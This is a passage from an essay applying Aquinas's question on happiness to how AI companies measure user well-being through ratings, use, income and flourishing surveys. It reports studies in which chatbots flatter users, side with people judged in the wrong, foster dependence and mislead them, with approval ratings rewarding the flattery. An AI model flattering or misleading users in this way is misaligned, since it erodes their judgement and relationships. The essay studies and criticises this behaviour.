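A chatbot could also affect how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week study, people who had used a flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. When participants could choose between styles of answer, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

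This is the clearest evidence here that satisfaction with a chatbot and satisfaction with another part of life can move in opposite directions. But it only shows how people feel. People who are less satisfied with their friends may not have worse friendships, and a few may have noticed real faults in them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these trials, came from Google DeepMind and studied chatbots that have information about the user. For five days in a row, 992 people asked for relationship advice. One chatbot had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a description based on a long questionnaire. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personal information. Personal information did affect how much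 they disclosed and how they received advice. In the British trial, too, memory of earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their health.

A rating can therefore depend on how long someone has used a chatbot as well as on how good its answers are. But users do exercise some judgment. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom took an AI system's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. Approval is probably a better sign of benefit when users can judge the reasons for themselves.

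### Which models the studies tested

An earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the 11 models studied, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. It already sided with people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so withdrawing the update did not remove the problem.

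The researchers finished these tests in August 2025, and their figures may not hold for models released since. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how far they tried to form a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. At Anthropic, the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of misleading users, or of replacing their judgement, also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the new models caused the increase, since users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started rating it.

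The experiments on people should go out of date more slowly. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o whether to take the user's side, and Kirk and colleagues set their chatbot's warmth themselves. If newer models flatter less, fewer users will be flattered, but there is no obvious reason why those who are would react differently.

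## What the argument implies for AI systems that track user well-being

Aquinas argues that happiness does not consist in wealth, honour, fame, power or pleasure. He does not argue that these goods are no evidence of happiness, and that would not follow from his conclusion. A certain kind of rash gives a doctor good reason to suspect measles, even though the rash is not the disease. A developer who tracks well-being by counting thumbs-up clicks could therefore accept everything in question 2 and keep the same method.

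Aquinas gives several of these goods some weight as evidence. He calls honour a sign of excellence, and he says that delight comes from having a good or seeming to have one. On his account, a woman who is pleased with a chatbot's answer has got something good from it, or thinks she has. Money is evidence because people need some of it to live well, not because it results from living well. A rise in a poor woman's income is therefore a reason to expect her life to improve. Power is weaker evidence, because she might use it well or badly.

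Aquinas never discusses how to measure a person's happiness, so applying question 2 to AI systems means extrapolating from his remarks on signs, delight and desire.

### What a rating is worth as evidence

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears with what it signifies than without it. Suppose 60 out of 100 answers about tax help the people who asked. If 90% of the people with helpful answers click thumbs up, and 30% of the others do, helpful answers get 54 clicks and unhelpful ones get 12. A click then raises the chance that an answer helped from 60% to 82%.

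Suppose 60 out of 100 answers about family quarrels help, mostly by telling people something they don't want to hear, and the other 40 only flatter them. If 60% of the people who get helpful answers click thumbs up, and 80% of those who get flattering ones do, helpful answers will get 36 clicks and flattering ones 32. An answer with a thumbs up is then less likely to have helped than an answer picked at random (53% compared with 60%). These figures are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that conversations likely to mislead users got more approval than average.

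Several of Aquinas's remarks help to explain why people don't always approve of what benefits them. One is that a person can delight in something that only seems good. If a man has a cancerous mole on his back and a chatbot tells him it is harmless, he will be relieved and may give the chatbot five stars.

A person can also delight in a good that she only hopes for or remembers. A woman who reads in an AI system's answer that her business plan will make her rich enjoys the prospect, and she rates the answer months before anyone can know whether the business will succeed. Another may give an app a high rating because it helped her through a bad week last year.

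A rating is also a kind of praise, and Aquinas says people often praise what they do not understand. He thinks people want honour from good judges because such honour is better evidence of their worth. By the same reasoning, an accountant's approval of a tax answer should count for more than a student's.

On Aquinas's view, companies that take rising use as a sign that people benefit would also need to know why it is rising. He took the miser's endless craving for money as evidence that money does not satisfy him. In the same way, a man may spend more hours with a chatbot every week because it does not give him what he is looking for. But Aquinas also says that people love the highest good more as they come to know it better, and something similar can happen with lesser goods. A woman who practises Portuguese with a chatbot may use it more each week because she is making progress. To tell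 these users apart, a company could ask whether they still like using the chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did.

### A potter and her assistant

Suppose Nadia, a potter, earns €2,000 a month and asks an AI assistant to help her sell her bowls. It writes her posts, suggests prices and answers customers. After a year she earns €5,000 a month, and her followers have gone from 800 to 90,000. She uses the assistant for three hours a day instead of twenty minutes, and she always gives it five stars. The assistant is a success by all these measures.

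The table applies Aquinas's four general reasons against external goods to each measure.

| | Income | Followers | Top ratings | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad people have it | She could earn as much by selling factory bowls as handmade | She could attract as many by mocking other potters | A swindler gives five stars for a convincing letter | A stalker spends hours looking for an address |
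| Its owner can lack other goods | She has no time to see her sister | None of them would visit her in hospital | She likes the assistant and is bored with her work | She talks to hardly anyone else |
| It can harm its owner | Big orders injure her wrists | Strangers send her abuse | She trusts the assistant and stops checking its sums | She sleeps less |
| It often comes from outside | A café chain happens to want bowls | One video spreads by chance | The assistant flatters her | The app keeps sending reminders |

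Single examples like these are enough to show that external goods do not constitute happiness, but income and followers may still be good evidence of it, since a sign that sometimes misleads can be useful. To decide how much weight to give Nadia's income, the company would have to find out how often people like her earn more but live worse. The four reasons are therefore most useful to a developer as a checklist. The company could ask how she gets her money, what else in her life has changed, whether her success is harming her, and how much of the work she does herself.

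The last of these matters especially with AI, because an assistant can bring a person money and admirers while she does very little. If the assistant writes all of Nadia's jokes, her followers are laughing at its jokes, whereas if it explains glaze chemistry and she learns to make better bowls, the skill is hers. She might give the assistant five stars either way. If Stenberg reads Aquinas correctly, the company would learn more by asking whether she still makes pots and likes making them than by looking at her sales.

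Her income is still worth knowing. At €2,000 a month she may have been behind on the rent and sometimes unable to pay for the electricity to fire her kiln. The first extra €1,000 may have let her do her work properly, which Aquinas would count as a real benefit, and the next €2,000 may have made less difference. A rise in income is better evidence of benefit for users who lack something they need than for users who don't.

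### Catholic writers on AI and fulfilment

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, came out with Pope Francis's approval on 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. It says that some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, but that only communion with God can truly satisfy these longings. Aquinas reaches the same conclusion in article 8, but the note states it in passing and omits his arguments against the rival goods.

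The note also says that a person's worth does not depend on skills, achievements or success. This is a claim about dignity, which according to the note everyone has and nobody can lose, whereas a person can lack happiness. The claim is a good reason not to value successful users more than others, but it doesn't rule out success as evidence of how a user's life is going.

The note's warning about "digital reductionism" applies more directly to measurement. The danger is that people will set aside whatever they cannot quantify, and then forget it or decide that it doesn't matter. The company has exact figures for Nadia's sales and none for her friendship with her sister, so its staff may ignore the friendship without ever deciding that it is unimportant.

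The note also quotes the French writer Georges Bernanos, who feared that more and more people would grow up wanting only what machines can give. If he was right, satisfaction could rise because people want less. A man who no longer wants friends will find it easier to be content with a chatbot. Aquinas would not call him happier for it, because he still lacks something that human beings are made to want.

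Pope Leo XIV raises a similar worry in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Case and VanderWeele, in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, report his warning that a program's imitation of conversation can create the illusion of a relationship, and that users may gradually lose the desire for human company. He also says that people should learn when not to use AI, but a company that measured its success by use would count the resulting drop in use as a loss.

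According to Case and VanderWeele, the Pope criticises decisions guided only by efficiency, control and profit, and notes the importance of measures that go beyond national income. He does not object to measuring well-being, but his own test is whether AI helps people become more humane and fraternal, which would be harder to measure.

Maniyakuparayil (2026), in *Algorithmic Pleasures & Human Happiness*, discusses goods much closer to those in question 2. He says that people on social media collect likes, followers, influence and fame as if they were possessions, and get a brief excitement from them but never the security of being loved. He draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's contrast between a life of having, in which people feel secure because of what they own, and a life of being, in which they use their own powers to love, think and create. He adds that designers optimise for engagement,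 so apparent satisfaction can hide the loss of what people need to live well. He argues from Fromm, Aristotle and the Vatican note, and does not use question 2.

Aquinas thinks happiness is having the last end, so he would not object to having itself. He would say that followers are the wrong thing to have. But he also thinks people have the last end through an activity, so he would agree with Fromm that owning things is not enough.

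Maniyakuparayil supports his case with a report that young adults have worse mental health in richer countries. This is weak evidence against algorithms, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. He also reports that people with major depression had 51% fewer symptoms after eight weeks with a therapy chatbot. He gives no figure for a comparison group, and some of these people would probably have improved without the chatbot. But if it caused even part of the improvement, it gave them some of the health that Aquinas thinks happiness in this life requires.

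### Measuring more of a life

Some researchers want AI companies to measure several parts of a user's life. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) define flourishing as the degree to which every part of a person's life is going well, including her community and surroundings. They measure it using a short questionnaire with two questions on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Their sense of "happiness" is narrower than Aquinas's, since it is only one of the six.

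Aquinas could accept much of this as a measure of imperfect happiness. VanderWeele and Teubner treat the first five domains as ends and financial security as a means to them, which is close to his view of money. They also agree with him that nobody flourishes perfectly in this life. Because they include character, a wicked man who has everything else would not count as fully flourishing. But they count health as an end, whereas Aquinas thinks the goods of the body serve those of the soul. They also have no separate domain for understanding the truth, which he ranks above every other activity.

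A company that adopted the six domains would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose Nadia's scores, out of 10, change like this in the year she uses the assistant.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7 | 8 |
| Health | 7 | 6 |
| Meaning | 8 | 7 |
| Character | 7 | 7 |
| Relationships | 8 | 4 |
| Financial security | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Nadia's average score has gone up slightly, although her relationships have collapsed. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes safeguards so that a gain in one part of life cannot hide a serious loss in another. Aquinas's argument from missing goods supports such safeguards. The paper also proposes a measure called Return on Flourishing, which compares what an AI system adds to people's lives with its costs, its risks and what else people could have done with the same resources. Nadia's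 year with the assistant should be compared with the year she would have had without it, and her old scores are only a rough guide to that.

People can misjudge how well they are doing when they answer a questionnaire, as Aquinas's account of apparent goods would lead us to expect. Dr Hale, who sold the useless tonic, might give himself a 9 for character. Ruan and colleagues therefore want to combine people's answers with evidence about their behaviour and circumstances. Their framework includes spiritual well-being, which Aquinas would welcome, though neither questionnaires nor records of behaviour could show whether someone was close to God. They have not tested the framework in a field trial, and they say it is not ready to be used as a reward in training AI systems.

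The MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* surveyed 1,025 Americans, using Harvard's flourishing index. Of these, 79% thought AI had been a good influence on their lives overall, and only about 4% thought it had been a bad one. This is evidence that most users do not feel harmed. But respondents had to compare their lives with what they would have been without AI, and a user whom a chatbot has misled may well count it as a good influence.

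VanderWeele and Teubner also want benchmarks for flourishing that developers could use to design and evaluate AI systems. They concede that such measures will always be imperfect, but think it is better to try than to go without them. They would like chatbots to send people back to friends, teachers or counsellors more often, and to ask users after a certain time whether they would be better off doing something else. They admit that this is difficult while companies gain from keeping users engaged. A benchmark for a chatbot's answers would also measure only the quality of the advice, and Nadia might ignore excellent advice about her sister.

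They also suggest randomised trials, which would show what happens to the people who use a product. A trial could find that Nadia and people like her were lonelier after a year, even if the assistant had given them good advice and they had rated it highly.

### The objection from paternalism

Suppose the assistant starts telling Nadia to work less and ring her sister. She replies that she was poor for fifteen years, that she has thought about it, and that she wants to be rich and well known. A software company seems to have no right to overrule her. She knows her sister and her own past, while the assistant has only what she has typed to go on. Even if she is making a mistake, she may be better off living with her own bad choice than having somebody else arrange her life.

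Ratings also protect users from developers. A company that can dismiss what its users say, on the grounds that it knows their real good, has removed a check on its judgement. It may be tempted to conclude that their real good includes more of its product. It may also be wrong, and its mistake could affect many people. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people a month use AI systems directly.

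Although they want AI to support flourishing, Laukkonen and colleagues warn that developers could build hidden values into a system, push users towards a narrow set of goals and present this as kindness. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user asks a system to help her live up to her own deeper aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets her aims. A user who wants a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

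A company that followed Aquinas's advice to trust the wise about human goods would first have to decide who is wise. It could ask philosophers, psychologists, priests or its own staff, and they would disagree. VanderWeele and Teubner, for example, think developers should abandon most or all chatbots meant for social relationships. A widower who talks to one every evening may think he can judge its value to him better than they can, and Locke's view that different things please different people would support him. Ruan and colleagues say that the public should help decide what counts as flourishing. That would make the decision more legitimate, but Aquinas would hardly expect the decision to be wiser, given what he says about majority opinion on money.

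Some philosophers hold a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which gives users even more authority. On this theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If Nadia wants fame more than friends and gets it, then on this theory she is doing well, and Aquinas would be wrong to call her mistaken.

However, the desire-satisfaction theory does not support relying on ratings, because a person can feel satisfied without getting what she wanted. Suppose 80,000 of Nadia's followers are fake accounts. She wanted people to admire her work, and most of her admirers do not exist. On this theory she has not got what she wanted, even if she never finds out and gives five stars for the rest of her life. Many defenders of the theory also count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. A rating from someone who does not know those facts is then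 weak evidence of her well-being, much as it is for Aquinas.

Aquinas and desire theorists still disagree about a well-informed Nadia who prefers fame. Aquinas thinks human nature makes her wrong about her own good. A desire theorist thinks no fact about human nature could make her wrong if she would still want fame after learning everything relevant. The evidence about chatbots cannot settle this, since the dispute is about what well-being is.

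Much of the paternalism objection is about who should decide, and a company can let Nadia decide without treating her rating as proof that she is doing well. In the same way, a doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment without recording that the patient has recovered.

This reply is not quite enough, because companies train AI systems on what they measure. If a company rewards its assistant whenever users see more of their families, the assistant will push people towards their families, whether or not they asked. But Aquinas thinks people reach happiness through their own actions, which they control by reason and free will. If the assistant tricked Nadia into ringing her sister, the trick might help their friendship, but she would not have used her own judgement. Aquinas therefore has grounds to prefer an assistant that gives reasons over one that steers people without their knowledge.

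Guidance that users have consented to can also do much of what Aquinas would want without asking them to accept his account of happiness. Suppose Nadia told the assistant when she first used it that she wanted more money so that she could take Fridays off to spend with her father. A year later she earns €5,000 a month and works every Friday. The assistant could remind her of what she said and ask whether she still wants those Fridays with him. This would apply Aquinas's point that people want money for what it makes possible, but Nadia would have chosen the purpose herself.

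This would not help a user who has always wanted fame for its own sake. The assistant's best policy may be to tell her once, honestly, what worries it was designed to raise, and then to help her as long as she harms nobody else. Aquinas would think she was choosing badly, but he could still accept the policy, since refusing to write her posts can't make her value friendship.

### Users who do not share Aquinas's theology

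Nobody needs to believe in God to see that relief at a wrong diagnosis does not make a patient healthy, or that a woman with 90,000 followers may be lonely. Article 8 also matters less to a developer than we might expect, because Aquinas thinks no one can have perfect happiness in this life, so no survey of users could find it. A company can at most help people towards imperfect happiness, and Aquinas's account of that mostly follows Aristotle, who was not a Christian.

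Religion makes more difference when people ask a chatbot what their lives are for. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest that the chatbot should refer them to other people, including friends, counsellors and priests. An atheist may not want to see a priest, but the chatbot can ask whether he does. The Vatican note goes further and calls it idolatry to put something people have made in the place of God. A non-believer has no reason to use that word, but he can agree with the note that AI makes mistakes and that people built it from human writing. He might conclude that AI is a poor authority on the meaning of life.

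VanderWeele says that people cannot outsource their reason, relationships, meaning and joy and expect to flourish. Believers and non-believers can both accept this and still disagree about which matters most. A benchmark that rewarded chatbots for sending people back to their friends might penalise one that encouraged a man to become a Carthusian monk, who spends most of his life alone and in silence. Aquinas would say the monk may be living the best life available on earth. A father of four who doesn't believe in God may think the monk is wasting his life, and would not want a chatbot to rank contemplation above his children. A company that used either ranking as its default would have to let users change it.
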